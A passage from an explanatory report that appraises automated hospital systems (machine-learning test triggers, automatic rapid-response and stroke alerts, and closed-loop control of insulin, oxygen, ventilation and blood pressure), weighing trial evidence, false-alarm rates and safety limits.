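The models learned to predict diagnoses, but Singh and colleagues counted a trigger as correct if the child had an associated diagnosis or if a doctor had ordered the test. This is sensible because an X-ray after a hard fall is useful even if it shows no fracture, so triggering one for a child who needed it should not count as a mistake.

But this definition still depends on the doctors' habits. Only about 11% of the urine tests that doctors ordered led to an associated diagnosis. Some of the others ruled out a plausible infection, and some were probably unnecessary, but the model gets credit for all of them. So the 91% figure does not mean that 91% of the children had a urinary problem. Only 1,271 children had one of the associated diagnoses that year. Even if the model had found all of them, they would make up 40% of its 3,175 orders.

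The sepsis model's 3% and the urine model's 91% are not comparable, because the researchers in New York counted a trigger as correct only if the child had sepsis. That standard is much stricter, and sepsis is a far rarer condition.

The measure of excess testing has the same limitation, because the reported 3% is the increase over what doctors already ordered. If doctors already order too many urine tests, the model would start some of the unnecessary ones early, and the 3% would not include them because the doctor would have ordered them anyway. Starting them early would still make it harder for the doctor to decide, after examining the child, that no test was needed.

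The data also come from only one hospital and one year. Because the researchers split the visits by date, the training data included no spring visits and the final test included no autumn visits, so the results may not hold for the whole year. The 20 most influential inputs for at least one model seem to include an encounter number, which rises as patients arrive. This number has no medical meaning, and every future patient will have a higher one than any in the training data.

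The models' false positive rates also differed significantly by sex for two tests, the urine dipstick and the abdominal ultrasound. When the researchers broke the results down by age, the only significant difference left was for the urine test between the ages of two and ten, with more false positives for girls. More girls than boys of that age would therefore be asked for a needless sample. The hospital did not record race or ethnicity at the time, so nobody could check whether error rates differed by either. The models did use the family's preferred language and the distance to their home, which might partly stand in for race and ethnicity.

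Letting the models send orders would make them harder to evaluate. At present a hospital can compare each trigger with what the doctor later ordered, but once the software sends the order, the doctor never makes that decision. A hospital could keep the comparison by randomly withholding one trigger in 20 and giving those children usual care. For the urine test, that would be about 160 children a year, who would wait as long as children do today.

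The claim that children the model misses lose nothing also needs checking after launch. Singh and colleagues describe two parallel paths, one for children the model picks out and one for everybody else. This works as long as staff treat children without an automatic order exactly as before. But nurses who get used to seeing automatic orders for sick children may take the absence of one as reassuring, even though the urine model would miss 70% of the children who need that test. Researchers who evaluated Epic's sepsis model similarly worried that hospitals relying on it might get a false sense of security.

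### Overtesting under directives

Standing approval can produce too many tests even when no model is involved. At North York General, another Toronto hospital, 40% of all laboratory tests came from the emergency department, according to Choosing Wisely Canada. Staff ordered almost half of those under medical directives, or nearly a fifth of the hospital's laboratory tests. *Reducing Unwarranted Variation in Emergency Department Laboratory Test Ordering* describes a similar arrangement in another department, where nurses order most laboratory tests at triage under a local guideline.

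North York General linked unnecessary testing to outdated directives, inappropriate use of directives by staff, and inconsistent ordering habits. Starting in 2014, the hospital revised the directives and trained its staff. Laboratory testing in the emergency department fell by 23% and stayed down over two years. The people who ran the project wrote the toolkit, which doesn't report patient outcomes, and there was no comparison hospital. Still, a drop of that size suggests many of the earlier tests had little value.

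Software would help with some of these causes and worsen another. It would reduce the effect of inconsistent habits by applying the same criteria to every patient. Singh and colleagues emphasize this advantage, and add that a hospital can change a model's behaviour without retraining its nurses. But software would also apply an outdated directive to every patient who met the criteria, at any hour, while an experienced nurse might quietly skip a test she knows nobody uses any more.

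A model trained on old records has a similar problem. If someone had trained one on North York General's records from before the revision and graded it as the SickKids study did, predicting an unnecessary test that staff had ordered would have counted as correct. The hospital could have revised its written directives in an afternoon, but the model would have kept ordering tests in the old pattern until someone retrained it or changed its thresholds.

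Choosing Wisely Canada advises hospitals to update directives every two to three years, review them annually and audit a random sample of their use each month. It also warns that two directives may order the same test for one patient. A program that searches for recent results before it orders a test could prevent many of these duplicates. It could also produce the monthly audit automatically, but someone would still have to judge whether the tests were worth doing.

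Models can also be used to reduce overtesting. *DEPLOYR*, which presents a framework for running models inside an electronic record, reports the silent deployment of 12 models that predict the results of common blood tests. When a clinician signed an order, each model estimated whether a particular result, such as haemoglobin or magnesium, would fall outside the normal range. A hospital could run the same check on orders that software starts, and hold back those whose results would almost certainly be normal. It would have to exempt tests that doctors order because a normal result would let them send the patient home.

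## Automatic escalation calls

An automatic page to a rapid response team only gets people to make their decisions sooner, while an automatic order for a lactate test replaces a decision that a doctor would otherwise have made. The page still counts as A3 if nobody approves it.

A needless call mainly harms other patients, so its harm, *C* in the formula for the acting threshold, changes from hour to hour. It is small on a quiet night and large if another patient's heart stops ten minutes later and the hospital has only one team.

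An automatic call also bypasses the ward's own staff, which can help when nurses are slow to call. Na, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score*, write that bedside nurses commonly hesitate to call the team. Nurses at their hospital, Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, could call it themselves, but nearly all the calls came from doctors. Na and colleagues infer that a nurse first told a junior doctor, who examined the patient and then phoned. An automatic call skips both steps, so it can also lose information that the nurse has. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, point out that models built on the record may miss such information. A nurse may know, for example, that a patient's pulse is fast because he has just walked back from the bathroom.

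### Who gets the alert

The mildest design alerts the ward's own staff. At Stanford Hospital, a model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from 31 measurements. When the score reaches 65 out of 100, an alert prompts the patient's nurse and physician to meet and go through a checklist, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. This design takes no critical-care time unless they ask for help, but it relies on people who may already be too busy. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration*, a randomised trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, the software paged the ward's nurse manager. The researchers later wrote that these alerts alone had brought no demonstrable improvement for patients.

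At Kaiser Permanente, a hospital group in California, a remote nurse reviews automatic alerts before contacting hospital staff. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the system. Every hour, a model estimates the chance that a ward patient will die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. If the chance is 8% or more, the specially trained remote nurse gets an alert, reviews the patient's record and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and phones the doctor, who may then start treatment, arrange a transfer, or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The hospital's staff don't see the score, to limit alert fatigue. The remote nurse keeps monitoring the patient and checks that the follow-up happens.

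The fastest design alerts the team directly, as Samsung Medical Center does. *Assessing Clinical Impressions of Early Warning Score Integration* (Tran, Ramchandani and colleagues, 2025) describes a less direct version that The Ottawa Hospital has tried for patients on continuous monitors. The team's nurse gets the alert but first phones or visits the ward, and if a reading looks wrong, she and the bedside nurse check the equipment. A formal team call follows only if they think the patient is deteriorating, so a loose sensor leads to a phone call instead of a team visit.

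### The Samsung Medical Center study

In August 2016, the 1,989-bed Samsung Medical Center began to calculate the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) automatically whenever a nurse entered a ward patient's readings. MEWS is similar to NEWS2 but uses only five measurements and leaves out oxygen. When the score was 7 or more, the software texted the medical emergency team, day or night, and the text counted as a call. The team was supposed to arrive within 10 minutes and finish its assessment within 30.

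Ward staff got no alert, but the patient list showed each score in colour, with red for 7 or more. The software made no calls about patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, but staff could phone the team about any patient. Kaiser Permanente's model scores patients with these orders and excludes only those receiving comfort care. That seems the better rule, because a patient who doesn't want resuscitation if her heart stops may still want antibiotics.

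Under the usual MEWS points system, the woman on the surgical ward would have scored 6 at 6 a.m. The software would have shown her in orange on the list but would not have texted anyone.

Na and colleagues compared 639 patients from the 41 months before the change with 957 from the 41 months after it, all of whom had a score of at least 7 when the team was called. The median time from the first reading that met the calling criteria to the call fell from 60 minutes to 34. Some delay remained, probably because one abnormal reading can meet the criteria before the total score reaches 7. Nurses usually took readings at least four times a day, and the software can respond only to readings that have been taken.

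Hospital mortality fell from 38.5% to 27.2%, unplanned admissions to intensive care from 71.8% to 41.2%, and the median stay from 29 days to 25. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the odds of death were 27% lower with the automatic system.

The share of visits that ended with only advice rose from 13.4% to 37.5%, and their number rose from 85 to 357. That is about seven more a month, which a hospital of this size could probably handle. The true number is higher, because the study counted only the first visit in each hospital stay. Some of the advice may also have been useful enough to justify the visit.

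### Why the drop in mortality may be misleading

Before August 2016, the comparison included patients only if someone was worried enough to phone about them. A patient who scored 7 but seemed all right to the ward staff wasn't counted. Afterwards the software called about such patients too, so the second group included more patients who were less ill. The median score fell from 8 to 7, the share of patients who needed resuscitation fell from 3.9% to 2.1%, and the share who needed rapid intravenous fluid fell from 35.3% to 21.1%.

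This change in the group could explain the whole drop in mortality. Na and colleagues left out patients who chose to limit their treatment after the team's visit, which leaves about 567 before the change and 850 after it:

| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 567 | 218 | 38% |
| After | 850 | 231 | 27% |
| Difference | 283 more | 13 more | |

Mortality could fall from 38% to 27% without the system saving anyone. This would happen if the system made no difference to the 567 patients whom staff would have phoned about anyway and only added 283 milder cases, of whom 13 died. The actual number of deaths rose slightly.

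That doesn't show that the system failed. In the earlier period, some patients may have reached a score of 7 and died without a call, and their deaths would be missing from the first row. A fair comparison would follow every ward patient who reached 7, whether or not anyone called the team. The statistical adjustment can't replace this. It covered age, diagnosis and several of the team's treatments, but the final model included neither the score nor how worried the nurse was.

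The number of unplanned admissions to intensive care also fell, from about 407 before the change to 350 after it, based on the reported percentages. Adding milder cases can lower a percentage, but not the number of admissions. Earlier visits may have prevented some of them. But medical practice also changes over seven years, and the team gave breathing support with high-flow oxygen or a mask ventilator to 49 patients in the later period, compared with 14 in the earlier one. Some of these patients might once have gone to intensive care.

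### Fairer comparisons

*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) avoids the problem by counting every patient on two medical wards of a British district hospital. The system paged the ward nurses and the rapid response team together, and some patients also wore wireless sensors. Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 of 2,263 (6.5%), and cardiac arrests fell from 14 to 2. Calls to the team rose from 405 to 524.

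Extra calls can't distort those percentages, but other changes at the hospital could. The fall in deaths was only just statistically significant. Among patients the team was called about, the number with do-not-resuscitate orders rose from 99 to 135. This may account for some of the fall in cardiac arrests, since staff would not attempt to resuscitate these patients. Recorded cases of severe sepsis fell from 21 to 1, a surprisingly large drop for a paging system to have caused. *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* (Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues, 2022) also compared the periods before and after the automatic relay of scores to the team began, in Riyadh. Resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days.

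Kaiser Permanente's evaluation is much larger and has a better comparison group. Its 19 hospitals started the programme at different times between 2016 and 2019, so Escobar and colleagues used records from hospitals that didn't have it yet to identify patients who would have triggered an alert. Both groups therefore reached the same threshold, in 15,487 hospital stays with the programme and 28,462 without it. Kaiser Permanente (2020) reported that 15.8% of patients with the programme died within 30 days of reaching it, against 20.4% without the programme. After adjustment for severity of illness and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

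This is the strongest evidence that automatic alerts can save lives, but it supports the programme as a whole, which included rapid response nurses on duty at all hours with no patients of their own. A hospital that bought the model without the nurses would have little reason to expect the same result. The starting order was random for only the first three hospitals, so some differences between early and late starters may remain.

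The randomised evidence is less encouraging. *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) returned to the wards at Barnes-Jewish, but tested alerts to the rapid response team. A computer randomly assigned 571 patients who triggered an alert. For 286 of them, it sent the alert to the phone of the team nurse, who had instructions to respond within 20 minutes. For the other 285, it hid the alert from everyone. Rates of transfer to intensive care were almost equal (17.8% with the alert and 18.2% without), and so were death rates (7.3% and 7.7%). The average stay was shorter with the alert (8.4 days instead of 9.4).

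The trial was too small to show whether the alerts affected deaths. Its confidence interval ranges from about half the odds of dying to odds about three-quarters higher, which is compatible with the benefit that Kaiser Permanente found. Both groups were also on the same wards, where staff were already calling the team more often each year. The timing of the alerts may matter too. Among patients who went to intensive care, the median alert came 27 hours before the move, so a nurse who arrived within 20 minutes of an alert may have found little to treat, whereas Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses continued to monitor patients.

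In *Mortality and Length of Stay Trends* (2016), Kollef and colleagues report that mortality on the same hospital's medical wards fell from year to year through 2014, after it introduced the team and then the alerts. But when the researchers randomly withheld the alerts in 2013, it made no visible difference to mortality. Before-and-after studies therefore need caution, because the trend alone could suggest that the alerts reduced deaths.

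More recent trials have had conflicting results. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two. CoMET displayed each patient's risk on a screen that staff could choose whether to look at, and it did not improve outcomes. CONCERN, whose model draws on nurses' entries in the record, significantly reduced mortality, though largely in the setting where the model was developed. The paper also cites a Cochrane review, which concluded that conventional scores and rapid response systems may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests and deaths.

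*Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) is an overview of 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. It shows that the scores predict fairly well which patients will die soon. In emergency departments, NEWS ranks a patient who will die within 24 hours above one who won't 88% of the time. But studies of hospitals acting on the scores found inconsistent effects on deaths, cardiac arrests and intensive care admissions. Correctly identifying a patient at risk may not change the outcome if staff respond late or can do little to help.

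Kim and colleagues' trial, VITAL-MD, should add better evidence in 2027. Four Korean hospitals switched in random order from conventional scores to DeepCARS, a model that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs. The planned enrolment was about 72,700 patients, and recruitment ended in March 2026. The main comparison covers patients who cross the model's alert threshold, as in Kaiser Permanente's evaluation.

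The trial is designed to detect a 40% reduction in cardiac arrests, which is ambitious, and it could miss a smaller but worthwhile benefit. Staff aren't required to respond to alerts, so if the result is disappointing, it may be hard to tell whether the model was poor or staff ignored it, although the researchers plan to analyse compliance. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software.

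### Stroke teams

Automatic calls have a clearer benefit in stroke. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, specialists can thread a tube from the groin and pull the clot out, but the procedure works less well the longer the patient waits. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested software that looks for such a clot on a CT scan of the arteries. The software takes less than five minutes on average and alerts stroke team members on their phones, where they can view the scan and message each other.

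Four hospitals in the Houston area turned on the alerts one at a time, in random order except that the main teaching hospital went last. The trial covered 243 patients who had the procedure. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes before the alerts, and with them the time was 11.2 minutes shorter after adjustment. This figure was almost unchanged after adjusting for the gradual improvement that hospitals tend to make anyway.

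Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but saving 11 minutes could hardly explain so large a drop, and the trial found no difference in how many patients regained independence. The trial included only patients who had the procedure, so it can't show how often the software alerted the team unnecessarily. Other, non-randomised studies found similar time savings. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review, cites one in which treatment started 15 minutes sooner and transfers from smaller hospitals were 37 minutes faster.

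Automatic calls suit stroke better than general deterioration. Staff had already raised a stroke alarm before the scan, so the software analysed scans from patients who were likely to have a clot. The scan shows the clot itself, whereas a high MEWS can have many causes. Staff also know what to do next, and much of the delay comes from assembling the team.

A heart attack caused by a blocked artery is similar, because an electrocardiogram can show signs of the blockage and a specialist team has to assemble to open the artery. But computers sometimes misread electrocardiograms, as the study of wrongly labelled atrial fibrillation showed. At night, a false call could bring several people in from home.

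### False calls for each true one

Deterioration is rare in any one shift, so even a good trigger produces mostly false calls. Romero-Brufau and colleagues recorded 169 events in 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one nursing shift) at the Mayo Clinic, a rate of 0.54%. Suppose a hospital has 500 ward patients and two shifts a day. In ten days it has 10,000 patient-shifts and, at that rate, 54 events. Suppose also that the trigger finds half of these and fires in 3% of the other shifts:

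54 × 0.50 = 27 true calls

9,946 × 0.03 = 298 false calls

298 ÷ 27 = 11 false calls for each true one

That makes about 32 calls a day, of which three are correct. If each call takes half an hour, the team spends 16 hours a day responding, including about 15 hours on patients who didn't need it.

Having a remote nurse screen the alerts would greatly reduce the team's workload. At five minutes a record, she could review all of them in under three hours a day. If she dismissed 80% of the false alerts and mistakenly dismissed 10% of the true ones, the team would get 24 true calls and 60 false ones in ten days, or 2.5 false calls for each true one, and would spend about four hours a day on them. In the same ten days, she would dismiss the alerts of three patients who needed the team. The hospital could instead raise the alert threshold, but the trigger already misses half the events and would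 then miss more.

The accuracy of real triggers varies. Kollef and colleagues expected 30 of every 75 patients with an alert to need intensive care, or 1.5 false alerts for each true one. In the trial, 103 of 571 did, or 4.5 false alerts for each true one. When Stanford's hospital tested its threshold, the positive predictive value and sensitivity were both 20%, so it gave four false alerts for each true one and missed four in five events. Nadler, who reviewed the Barnes-Jewish trial for the medical publisher Relias Media, cites a version of that hospital's alert that found almost 90% of transfers to intensive care, but only 15.2% of its alerts were right, or 5.6 false alerts for each true one. He concluded that the alerts took up time and resources without bringing any benefit.

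The label "false" is too harsh for some of these calls. If the outcome is transfer to intensive care, a patient who needed oxygen and a change of antibiotics but stayed on the ward counts as a false alert. So does a patient whom the team treated early enough to prevent a transfer, which means that effective treatment makes the trigger look less accurate. This second problem does not affect the patients in the St. Louis trial whose alerts were hidden, 18.2% of whom needed intensive care.

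### If nobody answers

An escalation ladder sets out who should be called next. Most hospital ladders are based on how ill the patient is. On Subbe and colleagues' wards, the nurse in charge should be alerted to a score of 3 or more. At 6, a resident doctor and a nurse practitioner from the rapid response team should also be alerted, and at 9, so should the senior doctor on call. The woman on the surgical ward had a total of 5, which would have triggered a call only to the nurse in charge.

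An automatic system needs a second ladder that goes by time, because a page can reach a phone in a locker. A nurse who phones a colleague and gets no answer tries someone else, but software does so only if the hospital has decided whom to try and when. The published studies give response times, such as 10 minutes in Seoul and 20 in St. Louis, but say little about what happens if nobody responds. A ladder for the woman's ward might look like this, though the times are only an illustration:

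| Minutes without a reply | Score of 5 or 6 | Score of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Her nurse and the ward doctor | The rapid response team and her nurse |
| 5 | | The intensive care doctor on duty |
| 10 | The nurse in charge | The hospital operator, who phones a senior doctor |
| 20 | A more senior surgeon | |
| 30 | The rapid response team | |

At six in the morning the patient's nurse may be washing someone else and the ward doctor may be in the operating theatre. The nurse in charge would get the call at ten past six and could go to the patient's bed. If nobody replied, the rapid response team would come at half past. Unlike in approval by silence, a lack of reply here brings more people to the patient, and the treatment still waits for one of them to decide.

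The hospital has to define what counts as a reply to an escalation call. If tapping "seen" on a phone stops the escalation, a doctor can tap it in the operating theatre and then forget. It is safer if the tap pauses the escalation for a few minutes and only a new set of readings or a note from the bedside ends it. Staff can also fail to respond because they assume the system has already called someone, so each message should name the people who have replied.

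Short intervals get help sooner but send more false calls to senior staff. If one in five of the 325 alerts in the earlier example reached the last step because the ward was busy, the team would get 65 calls in ten days, about 60 of them false. The hospital should count how many alerts reach each step. If many reach the last one, the ward probably has too few staff or too many alerts, and shorter intervals would only move the extra work to the team.

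Adding more steps also helps less than it seems to, because several people can miss a page for the same reason. If each of three people missed one page in ten for unrelated reasons, all three would miss only one page in a thousand. But when a patient's heart stops, the nurse, the ward doctor and the rapid response team may all be at that bed and miss a page about another patient. The last step should therefore reach someone who would not be there, such as the hospital operator, who can keep phoning until a person answers.

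## Closed-loop monitoring and treatment

In a closed loop, software measures the patient, acts, measures the result and adjusts its next action, without a human decision in each cycle. After an automatic escalation call, people still decide what to do for the patient. Hospitals already use closed loops for a few narrow tasks, such as adjusting a ventilator.

### Open and closed loops

Insulin, which lowers blood glucose, is a simple example. A pump that delivers one unit an hour regardless of the patient's glucose level is an open loop, because the glucose level has no effect on the dose. In a loop with a clinician in it, a program suggests a new rate after each glucose reading and a doctor accepts or rejects it, so the readings affect the dose only through the doctor. In a closed loop, a sensor sends its readings to a controller, the program that calculates the dose, and the controller changes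 the pump's rate itself.

Seger and Cannesson (2020), in *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia*, compare a closed loop to a car's cruise control, which measures the car's speed and adjusts engine power to hold the speed the driver set. They use "open" more broadly, for any loop that a person has to complete.

On Liu and Liu's scale, a loop that includes a clinician is A1 or A2, and a closed loop is at least A3. Keeping a clinician in the loop can work well. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients*, a randomised trial in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, software recommended insulin doses and physicians decided whether to use them. Physicians widely accepted the recommendations, and glucose control was no worse than when endocrinologists chose the doses. But a doctor can review only a few doses a day. If the dose has to change every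 few minutes, someone would have to stay by the pump overnight to approve the changes.

### Four cycles of feedback

The simplest controller changes the dose in proportion to the gap between the measured value and the target:

change in dose = *K* × (measured value − target value)

The gain, *K*, sets how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose a patient is getting 1 unit of insulin an hour and has a glucose of 16 mmol/L, the target is 8, and *K* is 0.1 units an hour for each mmol/L. Suppose also that each extra unit an hour lowers this patient's glucose by 5 mmol/L, with the full effect showing at the next reading.

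| Cycle | Glucose (mmol/L) | Gap | Change in rate (units an hour) | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | +0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | +0.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | +0.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +0.1 | 2.5 |

The gap between the patient's glucose and the target halves in each cycle. The formula doesn't account for the cause of the high glucose or the patient's sensitivity to insulin. In a less sensitive patient, the same controller would still reach the target, but more slowly.

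### Delay and faulty sensors

Insulin given under the skin takes time to work. Suppose each change in rate in the example takes two readings longer to show. The glucose readings are then 16, 16, 16, 12, 8, 4 and 2. The first three show no improvement, so the controller keeps raising the rate. When the glucose reaches the target at the fifth reading, the pump is running at 3.8 units an hour, although the patient needs only 2.6. Two readings later the glucose is 2, low enough to cause a seizure or unconsciousness.

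A smaller *K* would make this less likely, but it would also leave the patient's glucose high for longer. The other remedy is to account for insulin that hasn't taken effect yet. Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery for Glycemic Control in Noncritical Care*, tested a controller that does this using model predictive control. It forecasts the patient's glucose under different doses and picks the dose with the best forecast.

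A faulty sensor is harder to deal with. If the target is 8 mmol/L and the sensor reads 4 too high, the controller adds insulin until the screen shows 8 and the true glucose is 4, close to the usual limit for low blood sugar. Nobody can detect a constant error like this from the loop's own readings, because the loop brings them to the target whether or not they are accurate.

The only protection against a wrong sensor reading is a separate measurement. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) recommends that staff check a new sensor against ordinary blood tests for the first 24 hours, and again whenever its readings don't fit the patient's condition. If the two disagree, staff should act on the lower one, because low glucose is the more urgent danger. Poor circulation, severe anaemia, pressure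 on the device and some drugs can all distort the readings, and many drugs used in hospitals have not been tested for this effect. The sickest patients, who often have poor circulation and take several drugs, may therefore have the least reliable readings.

Sometimes the sensor works properly, but the signal changes for a reason the controller can't correct. Seger and Cannesson give the example of a ventilator that adjusts a patient's breathing based on the carbon dioxide in the exhaled air. A blood clot in the lung or a disconnected tube also changes that measurement, but adjusting the breathing doesn't fix either problem.

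### Ventilators and oxygen

The largest recent trial of a closed loop in adults tested a ventilator program called INTELLiVENT-ASV. The program adjusts the size and rate of breaths according to exhaled carbon dioxide, and the oxygen supply and air pressure according to the patient's blood oxygen level. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) compared it with ventilation that staff adjusted under a strict protocol, in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland.

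Among the 1,201 adults analyzed, the median number of days alive and off the ventilator over 28 days was 16.7 with the closed loop and 16.3 without it, a difference that was not significant. *ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the trial, gives 28-day mortality as 37.2% with the closed loop and 36.5% without it. Survivors spent 3.3 days on the ventilator with the closed loop and 2.6 without it, so there is no sign that the closed loop got patients off the ventilator sooner.

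The closed loop kept the ventilator's settings in a safer range more of the time, though only 13% of patients had enough data for this comparison. Severe lack of oxygen was also less common (16.0% versus 21.1%), but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

Smaller trials had suggested that automated systems shorten time on a ventilator by about a quarter. This trial may have found no benefit because its comparison group was treated carefully. Staff had to check at least three times a day whether each patient could manage with less support, which many hospitals do less reliably. The Bottom Line suggests that automation might help more in places with fewer trained staff, but the trial didn't include any such places.

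Very premature babies need extra oxygen, but too much can damage their eyes and too little can injure or kill them. Their oxygen levels also swing widely, so nurses adjust the supply repeatedly. *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes* (2026) reports a trial with 1,082 babies, born at 23 to 27 weeks, in 32 intensive care units in Europe and China. In one group, the ventilator adjusted the oxygen automatically and nurses also made adjustments. Death or a serious complication of the bowel, lungs or eyes occurred in 206 of 534 babies (39%) in that group and 222 of 538 (41%) in the other.

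The trial stopped early because it enrolled too few babies, and its confidence interval is wide enough to include either a useful benefit or some harm. The software malfunctioned in four serious incidents, none of which caused apparent harm. The researchers consider long-term use safe as a way to reduce nurses' workload, but they want hospitals to have the algorithms tested before routine use.

Automatic oxygen control also keeps older patients in the target oxygen range for longer, as intended. *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients*, a review, found this improvement in seven studies, though its size varied widely.

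*Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* warns that automatic oxygen control may mask a baby's deterioration and delay urgent treatment. A nurse who has to turn up the oxygen five times in an hour will realise that the baby's lungs are getting worse. If a controller makes the same five changes, the blood oxygen level on the screen stays normal. An alarm that monitors only this level would not sound until the controller could add no more oxygen, so it should also monitor how much oxygen the baby is getting.

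### Insulin in hospital

The results for insulin are better, at least for glucose control. ADA Meeting News' *Automated insulin delivery demonstrates efficacy in glycemic management in the hospital* (2026) reports that patients with difficult-to-manage glucose did better with automated insulin than with several injections a day. According to the trial's protocol, *Automated Insulin Delivery for Inpatients with Dysglycemia (AIDING) Randomized Controlled Trial*, the patients were on general wards in several hospitals and took part for up to ten days. Both groups had continuous glucose sensors, so the advantage must come from automating the insulin and not from having a sensor.

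Bally and colleagues' earlier trial doesn't separate the two effects. It included 136 adults with type 2 diabetes on general wards in Bern and Cambridge. For 70 of them, a controller on a tablet computer read a sensor under the skin and adjusted an insulin pump for up to 15 days. The other 66 had their usual injections and wore sensors whose readings were hidden from staff. Glucose was in the target range (5.6 to 10.0 mmol/L) 65.8% of the time with the closed loop and 41.5% with injections.

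The median daily insulin dose was 44.4 units with the closed loop and 40.2 with injections, which was not a significant difference, so the gain seems to have come from giving insulin at better times. Blood tests found glucose below 3.5 mmol/L three times in the closed-loop group and nine times in the injection group.

The controller received no information about meals, so it could respond only after the patient's glucose had started to rise. This delay probably explains why control was better overnight (glucose was in range 74.0% of the time) than during the day (61.9%). Many other systems are "hybrid" closed loops, in which somebody announces each meal or requests a dose for it.

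Two smaller trials covered patients having surgery:

- *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026), a pilot with 49 patients, found 76.4% of the time in range with a hybrid loop and 61.2% with an ordinary insulin pump.
- *Perioperative Fully Closed-loop Versus Usual Care Glucose Management in Adults*, with 37 patients having major abdominal operations, found 80.1% with a full closed loop and 53.7% with usual care.

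The pilot used a wider target range (3.9 to 10.0), so its percentages are not comparable with those of the other trials. None of these trials was large enough to show whether better glucose control prevents complications or deaths.

Olsen and colleagues report that few hospitals have adopted these systems. They recommend that patients who arrive with their own automated pump keep using it if they can manage it safely, but that hospitals start new patients on one only with specialist advice. Some patients should not use one, including those with ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid that can occur when the body has too little insulin.

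### Blood pressure and sedation

Norepinephrine raises blood pressure within minutes by tightening the blood vessels, so it is well suited to feedback control. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (2026) cites observations that patients whose doses are adjusted manually are outside their target blood pressure range about half the time.

*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomised trials with 215 patients. Compared with manual control, closed loops increased the share of time that blood pressure was in the target range by 34 percentage points and reduced the share of time that it was low by 18 points. The trials found no difference in complications or in time spent in intensive care, but they were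 far too small to rule one out. Most lasted only for an operation or for two to four hours after it, usually with staff close by. The one trial in septic shock, with 39 patients, tested only how quickly a controller could take patients off vasopressors.

Sedasys, a sedation machine from Johnson & Johnson, failed for commercial reasons. It gave propofol, a sedative that can stop a patient's breathing, to healthy adults having a colonoscopy or a similar examination. The machine monitored oxygen, breathing, pulse and blood pressure, and repeatedly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. It automatically reduced or stopped the drug if the patient responded too slowly or the oxygen fell, but only a clinician could raise the dose.

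The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected Sedasys in 2010 and approved it in 2013, on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. Johnson & Johnson withdrew it from sale in 2016, citing poor sales. Anaesthetists had opposed the machine from the start. It was also limited to healthy patients and fairly light sedation, while many doctors preferred deeper sedation for these examinations. The staffing condition probably hurt sales too, since much of the machine's appeal was that a clinic could do without anaesthesia staff.

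Seger and Cannesson wrote in 2020 that no fully automated system for delivering anaesthesia had approval for commercial use in the United States. In some other countries, manufacturers already sold machines that adjust anaesthetic gas automatically.

### Limits, fallback and handing back control

Two documents set out how manufacturers should make closed loops safe, and both rely on much the same safeguards. IEC 60601-1-10, first published in 2007, is an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers. The FDA's guidance on physiologic closed-loop control, finalized in 2023, recommends what to consider and test before applying to sell such a device in the United States.

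*Limits* keep the dose within a range, whatever the formula gives. In the earlier example with delayed insulin, the glucose fell to 2, but a maximum rate of 3 units an hour would have kept it from falling below 6. The same limit would have helped with the sensor that read 4 too high, because the true glucose would have settled at 6 instead of 4. However, a patient who needs 4 units an hour would have high glucose until somebody raised the limit.

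A device switches to its *fallback mode* when it detects a fault, such as a lost sensor signal. The safe fallback depends on the treatment. An insulin pump can often stop for a short time, or run at a fixed rate a doctor has chosen. But a patient in shock could die if norepinephrine stopped suddenly, so the pump might hold the last rate that worked. Similarly, INTELLiVENT-ASV restores the previous level of support if a patient coming off the ventilator has faltering breathing or a drop in oxygen.

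Alarms have to alert staff when automatic control stops, and preferably show why. A fallback rate is safe only for a while, so the alarm also has to reach somebody who can take over. Olsen and colleagues suggest setting the low-glucose alarm at 4.4 mmol/L for most hospital patients, above the threshold for low glucose, to give staff time to act.

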